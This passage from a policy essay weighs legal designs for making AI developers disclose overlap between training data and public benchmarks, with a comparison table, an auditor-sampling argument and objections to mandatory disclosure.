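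A law requiring overlap figures would probably be easier to defend against xAI's objections. A percentage reveals hardly any trade secrets, and a company would have to publish one only if it chose to advertise a score. The main legal weakness would be the lack of an agreed method for measuring overlap. A compelled statement is harder to defend as plain fact if another reasonable method would have given a figure ten times as large.

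### Three designs for a rule

A law could require developers to publish their training data, publish overlap statistics, or let an auditor inspect the data in confidence. The earlier example shows what each requirement would give a reader. Model A scored 75% and model B scored 72%, but a fifth of the test was in A's training data.

| Design | What a reader would learn about A and B | Who could check it |
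|---|---|---|
| Summaries like the EU's | Perhaps that both used Common Crawl and more than 10 trillion tokens | Hardly anyone |
| Public training data | The overlap with this test or any other, once someone had searched for it | Anyone |
| Public overlap statistics | Overlap of 20% and 0%, and clean scores of 70% and 72% if the rule required them | Nobody outside the two companies |
| Confidential inspection | Nothing, unless the auditor published its findings | The auditor |

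Publishing training data would give readers the most information and let them check even tests written years later for overlap. But it would override licenses, expose personal information and give competitors the results of expensive work, so lawmakers are unlikely to require it of the largest developers. Courts would also take xAI's trade-secret argument much more seriously if a company had to release the datasets themselves.

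A short rule could require anyone who advertises a score on a public test to publish, next to it, the train-test overlap found by a specified method and the score on the clean subset. Readers would then have the information they need when they see the score. But a developer could search carelessly or leave out an embarrassing dataset.

An auditor could catch both without repeating the whole search by comparing the files the training run loaded with the files the search covered, then rerunning the search on a random sample. If the developer's program had failed on 10% of the files, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). This would work only if the developer had kept good records. Zhang and colleagues suspect some companies haven't, so the law would have to require good records too.

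The last two designs therefore work best together, with the developer publishing the figures and the auditor confirming them, as already happens with listed companies' accounts. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, but the EU would still need to require developers to publish the overlap figures.

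### The case against compulsion

Opponents of mandatory disclosure can find plenty of evidence in the record so far. Two laws have produced dozens of documents, but most of those from large companies contain almost nothing that helps a reader interpret benchmark scores. A legal minimum can also become the most that a company will disclose. Anthropic voluntarily explained how AIME questions got past its filters. If a regulator could have fined it for an inadequate filter, its lawyers might have advised it to say less.

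A law could also lock in a poor method. A rule based on 13-gram matching would miss paraphrases, translations and much of what matters for AI agents, and companies would have little reason to search for anything else. Lawmakers could let a regulator set and revise the method, as the EU did with its template, but revisions take time and new kinds of training data appear every year.

Cost is a reasonable objection for small developers, though a rule could exempt them or provide a free program. Another objection is that regulators have more urgent work. An inflated score on a mathematics test rarely hurts anyone, and a business can test a model on its own documents before buying it. This objection is persuasive for most benchmarks, but much less so when a company cites a score as evidence that its model is safe or can be trusted with medical questions.

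Some companies would respond by no longer reporting scores on public tests. That might not be bad if they used well-run private tests instead, but they could also switch to tests of their own that nobody else can examine.

Neither law requires developers to report overlap, so the weak summaries don't show that such a requirement would fail. A more serious concern is that large developers have omitted information the EU's template does require, such as the list of domains. AI Accountability Lab reports that the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the summary requirement. If the office can't make OpenAI or Google list the websites they used, adding an overlap field to the template is unlikely to make them report overlap.
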